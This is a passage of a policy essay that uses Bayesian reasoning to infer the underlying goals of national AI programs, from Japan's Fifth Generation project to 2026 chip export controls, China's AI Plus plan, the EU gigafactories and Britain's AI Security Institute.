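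In 1983 ICOT was already holding open conferences, but openness was still largely a promise. A ministry seeking a market lead could have made the same promise and broken it later, so this was weaker evidence than a decade of published results would be. If the likelihood of the evidence is 0.5 under the market-lead objective, 0.9 under prestige and 0.7 under mission, the probabilities of those objectives become 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The separate supercomputer project should have lowered the probability of the market-lead objective a little more, although a ministry that wanted to lead in every kind of computer might have run both projects.

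The analyst would probably have been wrong about the companies. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had told American readers to expect large contributions from industry, but when Ahl interviewed Fuchi in April 1984, a few months after the cut-off, the companies had still given no money. Many of them had at first thought the project too idealistic, though Ahl believed they had since warmed to it. Fuchi told him that spin-offs were not a consideration for the project, because companies could pursue short-term benefits without a national program. He also thought it unrealistic to expect applications such as better-run fishing fleets within ten years. Adding the companies' refusal at its original likelihoods changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.42 and 0.43.

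An analyst using the procedure would have had good reason to doubt the alarming reading in 1983, and to mostly abandon it by the summer of 1984. The procedure would not have shown whether MITI cared more about prestige or its own mission. The hardware decision, which might have helped settle that question, came later.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

The five goals come from the same six programs they explain, so their fit is not surprising. The programs are also well documented and mostly famous, which may make them unusual. The twenty or so other national programs that Ray counted would be a better test. An analyst could infer a sponsor's goal from the first half of one of those programs, then check whether that goal predicts what the sponsor did in the second half.

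Hindsight is a problem at several points, and the CIA book has a chapter on it. Whoever assigns the likelihoods already knows that ICOT sold very little, and that knowledge also influences which documents from 1983 they look at. Participants' memories have the same weakness. Kahaner quotes Furukawa's account that the planners of 1979 to 1981 were discussing a move from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science, but Furukawa wrote this in 1993. Shapiro's 1983 report helps because it mentions original research and open results as aims nine years before anyone needed to excuse the low sales.

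Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent once the goal is known. These two partly overlap because the Fifth Generation's research was basic, which gave companies little reason to pay for it and MITI little reason to keep the results secret. The probability of the market-lead reading falls to 0.22 if an analyst counts only the companies' refusal to pay, and to 0.21 if the analyst counts only MITI's openness. That reading is still the least probable of the three, but 0.05 is too low. It is safest to group observations that share a cause and count each group once.

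Goals also change during a program. The Commission seems to have wanted stronger companies at first and a larger research role later. At DARPA, Kahn, Cooper and Squires wanted different things in different years. Combining evidence from the whole period gives an average that may not describe anyone's goal at any time. It is better to infer goals separately for each period and group of managers, even though this leaves less evidence for each inference.

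A sponsor may also be trying to deceive. Heuer discusses India's 1998 nuclear tests, before which American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts had treated a hypothesis that lacked evidence as if evidence had disproved it. He recommends asking whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true, and noting how easily someone could fake or conceal each item. Speeches and open conferences are fairly easy to stage. It would have been much harder to get eight rival companies to pretend for eleven years that they had little interest in a very profitable project. But a deceptive sponsor needs to hide only the part that matters. In Strategic Computing, for example, secret money passed in and out of the budget, and outsiders do not know what it paid for.

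The most serious weakness is the risk of circular reasoning. An analyst can easily infer that a sponsor wanted something because it survived, and then explain that it survived because the sponsor wanted it. Yarhi-Milo found a similar circle in American intelligence estimates, which used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces and then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions.

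Part of a program may survive because the people it pays have fought for it. Shapiro (1992) attended the workshop that evaluated ICOT in June 1992 and compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. One after another, supporters of logic programming praised the project and urged the officials to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro thought the software would die without ICOT's continuing support. An analyst who knew only that MITI paid for two more years of work might infer that the ministry was attached to ICOT, when the researchers may have wanted the extension more than MITI did.

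Survival is therefore good evidence of a sponsor's goal only when the sponsor gave up something to secure it, as the Commission did when it risked delaying ESPRIT to widen its role in research. A stricter check is to infer the goal from early choices and see whether it predicts later ones. The mission reading predicts MITI's early planning of a successor, but so does the prestige reading.

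## The United States and China today

Companies now pay for most AI research, so a government's research budget is a weaker guide to its aims than it was in the 1980s. Kyle Chan wrote for Brookings in March 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. The American government spends far less on its own AI programs. But officials in Washington and Beijing still decide which chips companies may sell or import, and which models agencies may buy. Those decisions cost somebody money, and several fit poorly with the national plans that the same governments had published.

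### What Washington announced

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centers and power supplies, and lead abroad. It calls for American companies to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, and for the government to keep advanced chips from adversaries. It does not settle how to treat slightly outdated chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy, which became one of the main disputes of 2026.

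In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models in one research platform. The order provided no money. The department's first awards under the Genesis name, announced in December, came to about $320 million, roughly 0.05% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Some of that money probably predated Genesis, because Congress had approved $150 million for the department's scientific AI models in July. Defense and intelligence spending on AI is separate and partly secret.

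*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a real state race, the "US National Project", in which the government itself races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. In their scenario, the government would have to combine the separate company projects, measure its lead and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Genesis does none of this. In spending, the United States is closer to their "Light-Touch" scenario, in which private companies lead and the government intervenes little.

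In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, created under President Biden, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained companies' contact for voluntary testing and kept evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing for these risks continued under a new president, so it is better evidence of a lasting aim than the new name. Lutnick also gave the center the job of assessing foreign models and opposing foreign regulation that would burden American companies, which suggests that he wanted it to promote American industry as well. That September it published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost and security.

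### The chips Washington would sell

American controls on AI chips have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster for its clients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licenses.

| Date | Step | Effect on China's access |
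|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of American chips by Chinese companies, and formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
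| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill | Tighter, if the bill becomes law |

The H200 came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Trump approved the sales after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25 percent of its H200 sales to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and take customers away from Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. That argument concerns security as well as business, but the 25 percent share only raises money, since it doesn't make the chips any less useful to an army.

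In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026. BIS allowed Tencent 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, and Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS approved some of the licenses before the Pentagon listed the buyers, so it was not always acting against a known warning. But officials who worried mainly about the Chinese military would probably have refused large technology companies with alleged military ties first.

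The records are better evidence of what Commerce would allow than of what China received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Sales then grew. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter before Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping. If the government took 25% of all those sales, it earned about $600 million, nearly twice the first Genesis awards.

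### Treasury, Commerce and Congress

Other departments objected to some of the sales. Two people told The Information that Kessler had instructed his staff to approve H200 exports over those objections. His decisions are evidence of what BIS's leaders wanted, and perhaps of what the White House wanted, but not of a single American policy.

The balance shifted within a few days in November. Huang resigned on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that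 he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had been investigating since 2024. According to Stanciuc's *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (2026), The New York Times had also linked Lutnick's family firm to a Malaysian data center that may serve Tencent. That doesn't show the link affected his decisions, but an analyst would have to include it among the possible explanations.

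BIS then issued the rule on remote access. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of which body made a choice. It shows that Lutnick's department was not the rule's real author, but it doesn't show whether Bessent wanted to restrain China, take over some of Commerce's territory, or both.

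The rule closes a gap that Chinese companies had used. They could not import the best chips, but they could rent them in data centers in other countries. Under the rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation), or about 760 H200s. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

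BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempted qualifying American companies, which only have to report what they ship to these countries. American cloud companies can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than their Asian competitors, so even the strictest rule of the year contains some industrial policy. When BIS canceled most of the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the rule's controls on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. A government secretly racing to build the most powerful model would probably have kept those controls.

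Congress went further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the Republican senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Democrats had also been pressing Trump on chip controls, including during Xi Jinping's visit in September (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Bessent thought the existing curbs only needed enforcing. Members of Congress can take a tougher position more easily than the president, who has to keep the trade truce alive and loses more when China retaliates.

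### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not fit well with either racing China or supporting American industry as the government's objective. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

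Federal courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

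The U.S. government's decision to label Anthropic a risk makes more sense as a way to guard against being denied supply than as an effort to stay ahead of China or support American industry. Staying ahead of China would have been a good reason to keep Claude, one of the strongest American models, available to the armed forces, and a government that put industry first would have avoided labeling a leading American company a risk. Indian officials in the 1980s resented having to use their Cray on its supplier's terms, and the Pentagon seems to have objected to Claude for a similar reason, although Claude's supplier was American.

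The California ruling supports another explanation, that officials wanted to punish a company for disagreeing with them. None of the five recurring goals covers that. The Pentagon's contracts with other AI companies would help distinguish this explanation from the insurance explanation, which becomes much weaker if the Pentagon has accepted similar limits from a competitor.

### Security, industrial advantage or both

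Most American decisions on AI serve both security and industry, so they reveal little about which matters more. The two goals conflict over selling chips to China. Under both Biden and Trump, the government has refused to let Nvidia sell its best chips there, although this costs the company sales in a very large market. The refusal also survived a trade truce with Beijing and the lobbying that won approval for the H200. This is the strongest evidence in the American case, and it puts a lead over China first among the five goals.

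Support for industry is a close second. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, he gave up part of the lead in exchange for sales, revenue and better relations with Beijing. Commerce also granted licenses for companies on the Pentagon's list, which suggests that it was less worried about military use than its announcements implied. The refusal to sell Blackwell chips could itself be an industrial policy that favors AI developers over chipmakers, since American AI companies benefit when their Chinese competitors are short of chips. The refusal therefore does not establish that the lead Washington wants is military.

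| Rank | Operative goal | Where the evidence is strongest | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lead over a rival | National Security Council, Treasury and Congress | No Blackwell sales to China, and limits on remote access |
| 2 | Support for domestic industry | Commerce and the White House | H200 licenses, CAISI's new tasks and the exemption for American companies |
| 3 | Insurance against denied supply | Pentagon | The Anthropic designation |
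| 4 | The sponsor's own budget and mission | Department of Energy, and perhaps the Treasury | Old money under the Genesis name, and a rule that others wrote for BIS |
| 5 | Prestige or institution building | White House | A comparison with the Manhattan Project, with little money behind it |

The first two places would change if the White House allowed sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, for example as part of a trade deal. That test may soon be useless, because the AI Overwatch Act, if it becomes law, would force the president to refuse the sales whatever he wants. A refusal would then be evidence only of Congress's aims, and an observer would have to watch the choices the law leaves to the administration, such as how many H200s it licenses and how strictly it enforces the rule on remote access.

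### China's plans for adoption

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan, which called for AI throughout scientific research, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and devices with AI built in by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who spoke on a panel in January 2026, described the plan as emphasizing diffusion and adoption over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) shows that he shared the panel with executives and global investors, who had good reason to welcome talk of markets.

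The targets are less demanding than they look, because they count devices such as phones and cars as well as agents, and manufacturers were already adding AI to those devices. C-DAC's promise of a gigaflop in 1991 was much easier to check. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarizing research on China's "investor-state", describes how local officials quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. The state also invests directly in companies through more than 2,000 government guidance funds. Local officials who have to report progress on AI Plus therefore have a reason to count generously, and may relabel projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

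The same summary quotes the researchers' view that in China AI "was not imagined as an end in itself". Zhao Ziyang used nearly the same words about advanced technology when he launched planning for the 863 Program in 1986. The similarity makes the announced goal more credible, since Chinese planners have for forty years described technology as a means to economic growth, but it is weaker evidence of what they fund.

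China's National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found two main commitments in the plan, to self-reliance and to spreading AI through the economy. The institute doubted that AI could solve all the problems Beijing expected it to, from an aging population to climate change, and raised questions about jobs and economic returns.

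State funding gives a rough idea of which commitment is more expensive. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two phases together. A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. The difference is an inexact measure of Beijing's preferences, because chip factories cost far more than software and local funds also invest in AI. But a government that cared only about adoption could have bought many more foreign chips with the same money, where US export controls allowed it.

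### Whether China is racing to general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing for superintelligence and the decisive power it might bring. He thought that Americans had built up the idea of a race themselves, and that believing in it could help to start one.

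Others who know Chinese policy debates reached similar conclusions. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that most influential advisers doubted AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising step toward it but probably not enough. The leadership had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether leaders wanted it at all. According to Chan, Chinese companies compete instead on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products.

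The opposing case also rests on Chinese statements. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI. According to American Affairs, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have both said they aim to reach AGI by building ever larger language models.

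These positions partly concern different people. Chinese founders can be racing while Chinese ministers are not, just as Kahn and Cooper wanted different things from Strategic Computing. But the founders depend on the ministers for import approvals and often for investment, so the ministers' goals explain more of what the state does.

Both readings also serve American interests. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI made the claim in a letter to the White House science office, in which it also asked for favorable policies on copyright and state regulation. Like Feigenbaum in 1983, it stood to gain from the alarm. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Americans who take the reassuring view, that China is focused on applications, mostly want Washington to focus on them too. They include the former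 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the retired general Jack Shanahan. CSIS agreed that the two countries were moving in different directions but thought the contrast hid harder questions about how AI spreads.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is weaker evidence of China's objectives than it seems. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it one factor among several. Distillation shows that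 the companies want strong models cheaply. It is a better way to catch up than to get ahead, and companies trying to sell useful applications would have as much reason to do it as companies trying to reach AGI.

Spending is also ambiguous. Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones, which could mean that China is not racing or that it would race if it had the chips. A government that could not buy enough chips to compete at the frontier would be sensible to emphasize applications, whatever its objectives. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on seeing what China does when it can get more chips.

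### The chips Beijing held back

China had that opportunity after December 2025, and Beijing mostly turned it down. In September 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing held back import approvals even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. By November 2026 the chips were piling up in Hong Kong, according to Stanciuc. Meanwhile, American officials had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers.

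China has gone further than India did with C-DAC by restricting the better foreign product while it develops its own. Its officials may think that Chinese chips will not improve unless Chinese companies have to use them. They may also want to reserve the market for companies such as Huawei. These motives are hard to separate, but if Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, blocking Nvidia does little for Huawei's sales and is mainly a way to move developers onto Chinese software.

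Suppose an observer initially thinks Beijing is equally likely to be prioritizing reaching AGI quickly or domestic supply. A government in a hurry would rarely turn away so many useful chips, so the probability of its doing so might be 0.2, against 0.7 for a government that puts domestic supply first. Beijing's refusal of the chips then lowers the probability that it is in a hurry from 50 percent to 22 percent. As in the Japanese case, the numbers are only illustrative.

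But Beijing gave up less than the number of chips suggests. While it was holding back imports, Chinese companies could rent American chips in Southeast Asia, including through Megaspeed, so even a government that was racing could have refused the H200 without losing much computing power. If the chance that a racing government would refuse was 0.4, the probability that China is racing falls only to 36 percent. Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips than the H200, or have feared that American officials could track or disable the chips, and either motive would be compatible with a race.

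The November 2026 rule may settle some of this. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get licenses. If Washington refuses most of them, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented capacity, and holding back chip imports will do more to slow their progress at the frontier. Beijing could then let American chips in, or accept the slower progress for the sake of domestic supply. Because Nvidia has stopped shipping for now, an observer would have to look for Chinese import approvals and not just count deliveries.

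### What China seems to want most

The import restrictions are the strongest evidence about China's objectives, even though rented chips weaken it. They indicate that China's main objective is insurance against being denied supply. The size of the chip fund and the five-year plan's emphasis on self-reliance support this conclusion.

| Rank | Operative goal | Where the evidence is strongest | Main evidence |
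|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurance against denied supply | Central government | Import approvals held back, and a 344 billion yuan chip fund |
| 2 | Support for domestic industry | State Council and local governments | AI Plus and the guidance funds |
| 3 | A lead over a rival | Company founders and some leaders | The 2030 goal, and founders who aim for AGI |
| 4 | The sponsor's own budget and mission | Local governments | Mandates that reward officials for reporting adoption |
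| 5 | Prestige or institution building | Central government | Mostly speeches, with few choices to test them against |

The second entry, AI Plus, has a broader announced goal than the label suggests. It is meant to make the whole economy more productive, including hospitals and government offices, rather than just help particular companies. The spending and adoption targets fit that goal reasonably well, and I see no strong reason to think the State Council is insincere about it.

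A lead over the United States ranks third among China's apparent objectives only if that means reaching AGI first. A researcher interviewed by Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia argued that diffusion is the "end game" because it determines how widely AI enters the economy and society. On that view, a government that spreads AI faster than its rival is also competing, but over a longer period and for a different goal. The Chinese evidence counts against a rush to AGI, but it does little to rule out a plan to lead the world in using AI by the 2030s. Similarly, the evidence on MITI did little to rule out its long-run ambitions.

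If Beijing let in large numbers of American chips and directed them to a few companies training the biggest models while relaxing its adoption targets, an observer would have good reason to move a lead over the United States to first place among its likely objectives. Either of the first two steps alone would be weaker evidence. A government that simply wanted cheaper computing for factories and hospitals would also import chips, and one that wanted to avoid waste would also concentrate them.

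## Europe, Britain and Japan today

China can turn away Nvidia's chips because Huawei makes a substitute. The European Union, Britain and Japan have no comparable substitute yet, so they are building their AI capacity mainly with American chips. Officials in all three nevertheless talk about "sovereign" AI, meaning models or compute under their own jurisdiction or control. They may want that control for its own sake, to help their companies, or to have a say in decisions that the United States and China would otherwise make without them.

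### Europe's seven gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centers for training and running AI models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, runs the bidding. After EU leaders met on 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU was mobilizing about €30 billion for the seven sites, and that technological sovereignty as a whole would take at least €500 billion (The Sofia Globe, *EU to mobilise billions of euro for AI Gigafactories, Europe's tech sovereignty*, 2026). Most of the €500 billion would come from private investors.

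The €30 billion also consists mostly of money that nobody has committed. The Commission hopes for €20 billion from private investors and up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion. The figures that EuroHPC presented to possible bidders in June, in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), add up to the same amount:

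| | Medium sites (4) | Large sites (3) | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money already secured, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money expected from the next budget, per site | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Smallest first phase, per site | 25,000 chips | 40,000 chips | 220,000 chips |
| Smallest full size, per site | 75,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 600,000 chips |

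The chip counts are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Member states are supposed to match the EU's contribution, which would bring the public total to €10 billion. But governments have not agreed on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. The secured EU money is about 3 percent of the €30 billion, or 7 percent if member states match it.

The public money is also a promise to buy computing time, which EuroHPC will pay for only once a site is working. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, but the builders must raise the capital first. Nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained and companies seldom submit large bids early. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites to February 2027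 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Some governments had therefore endorsed the program before they had found their share of the cost. The Commission later moved the deadline for the large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time.

### Who would control the sites

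The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the builders get hardware. It presents the letters as part of the EU's recent trade deal with the United States (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). Commission officials know how dependent this leaves Europe. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, slides for a July workshop, Ceccarelli (2026) put Europe's reliance on foreign AI technology at about 100 percent and called it a "chokepoint" outside Europe's control.

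European companies would run the sites. Each consortium must keep its core data under EU law and have a coordinator that is established in the EU and under EU control. The Spanish consortium, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing. The rules are looser about customers and equipment. Large foreign cloud companies may reserve capacity as "anchor customers" and keep operational autonomy over it. EuroHPC only encourages bidders to consider European chips, mostly in the second phase and where they are competitive.

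These rules help to distinguish two of the possible goals, insurance against losing foreign technology and support for domestic industry. European leaders say dependence on foreign technology could be "weaponized" against Europeans (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). If insurance against that were the Commission's first aim, it would probably have reserved the capacity for European users and paid extra for European chips. A sponsor that mainly wanted cheap computing for European companies would accept American chips, and would welcome American customers if they made the sites easier to finance. Support for domestic industry therefore fits the rules slightly better. Insurance fits almost as well, because Europeans could keep using installed chips for some years after a supplier cut them off, which they could not do with a foreign cloud service.

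The Commission's own mission is a plausible third objective. The Commission expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, with most of the money coming from the next EU budget (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). It will therefore negotiate that budget with at least seven governments already hoping for a site. ESPRIT worked similarly, with companies sharing the cost, partners in several countries and a link to the wider research budget. But ESPRIT's large companies made chips and computers themselves and kept IBM out of their planning group. The gigafactories will depend on American suppliers and may depend on American customers.

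### A target of 15 percent

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's compute to 15 percent by 2030. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes this as a target the EU has set, but EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that the Commission will first review the recommendations. In September, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026), a group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same share by the same year.

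Europe now hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*. The rest of the world is building too, so if world capacity grew fivefold by 2030, Europe would need fifteen times its current capacity to triple its share to 15 percent. The seven gigafactories at their smallest full size would hold the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, well short of the number of chips that American officials licensed for Chinese buyers in six months. The gigafactories alone cannot deliver the 15 percent, so if the Commission adopts that target, its treatment of private data centers will be better evidence of how seriously it takes it.

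Snabe gave less weight to having the strongest models. He told von der Leyen that the winner would be the society "best at putting AI to work in a responsible way". His six priority sectors, which include health, farming and robotics, fit that view. A lead over the United States or China is therefore the least likely of the five goals, although von der Leyen also wants the gigafactories to help Europe develop frontier models.

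### The delays to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of those duties. The duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and cars, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

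The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and official guidelines companies need in order to comply are still unfinished, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A government that wanted to spare its companies the cost would give the same reason, so the delay alone is weak evidence for either explanation. The way the new dates were set is more useful evidence. The Commission had proposed tying them to whether the standards were ready, but the EU's legislators replaced this with fixed dates (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Fixed dates give companies certainty and make it harder for the Commission to delay the rules further without another vote.

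The amendments did not repeal any duty already in force. Developers of general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. A wish to help industry can explain the delays but not the new bans. The AI Office's larger role would suit a Commission that wants a lasting place in AI policy, but the law needs an enforcer in any case.

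### Britain's plan and its institute

Britain has no general AI law. On 13 January 2025 its government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted all 50 recommendations. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a plan for the capacity needed to adopt AI widely, including compute, data and skilled people. Clifford also recommended expanding the state's AI research computers at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI.

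In 2025 ministers promised the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. That September Microsoft announced $30 billion of spending in Britain by 2028, so the unit's budget is at most about 2 percent of Microsoft's pledge. Part of Microsoft's money was for a supercomputer that the British company Nscale was to build at Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. The state's flagship supercomputer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014.

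A government whose main objective was insurance would worry about this foreign ownership. British ministers presented the American investment as a success, which suggests that they care more about having AI companies and data centers in the country than about who owns them. Support for industry is the objective that best fits this evidence, as long as it includes support for foreign companies operating in Britain. The Sovereign AI Unit is some evidence of a concern for ownership, but its funding is small.

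In 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models, a less common investment for a national AI program. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its public mandate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change came days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and four months before the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

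The new name and narrower mandate may both have been gestures toward the Trump administration, since the mandate dropped the subjects that American conservatives disliked most. But bias had never been the institute's main work, so the government gave up little, and it kept the costly part, a staff who can test other countries' models. The institute relies largely on companies agreeing to give it access, so it has an interest in staying useful to them and on good terms with Washington.

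The institute is the best evidence that Britain wants a say in international decisions about AI. A country without a leading AI company can still have officials who know what the leading models can do, which gives other governments a reason to consult them. Of the five goals, this is closest to prestige and institution building, which I would rank second for Britain. Ministers may also want to know about the dangers of AI, which would justify the same spending.

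The Alvey Programme also let companies' plans shape much of its work and gave large sums to established companies because the government could not judge the technology alone. But Alvey's companies were mostly British and received public money, whereas Microsoft is spending its own. Alvey also had no equivalent of the AI Security Institute, which examines other people's technology instead of developing Britain's.

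### Japan's law and its chip factories

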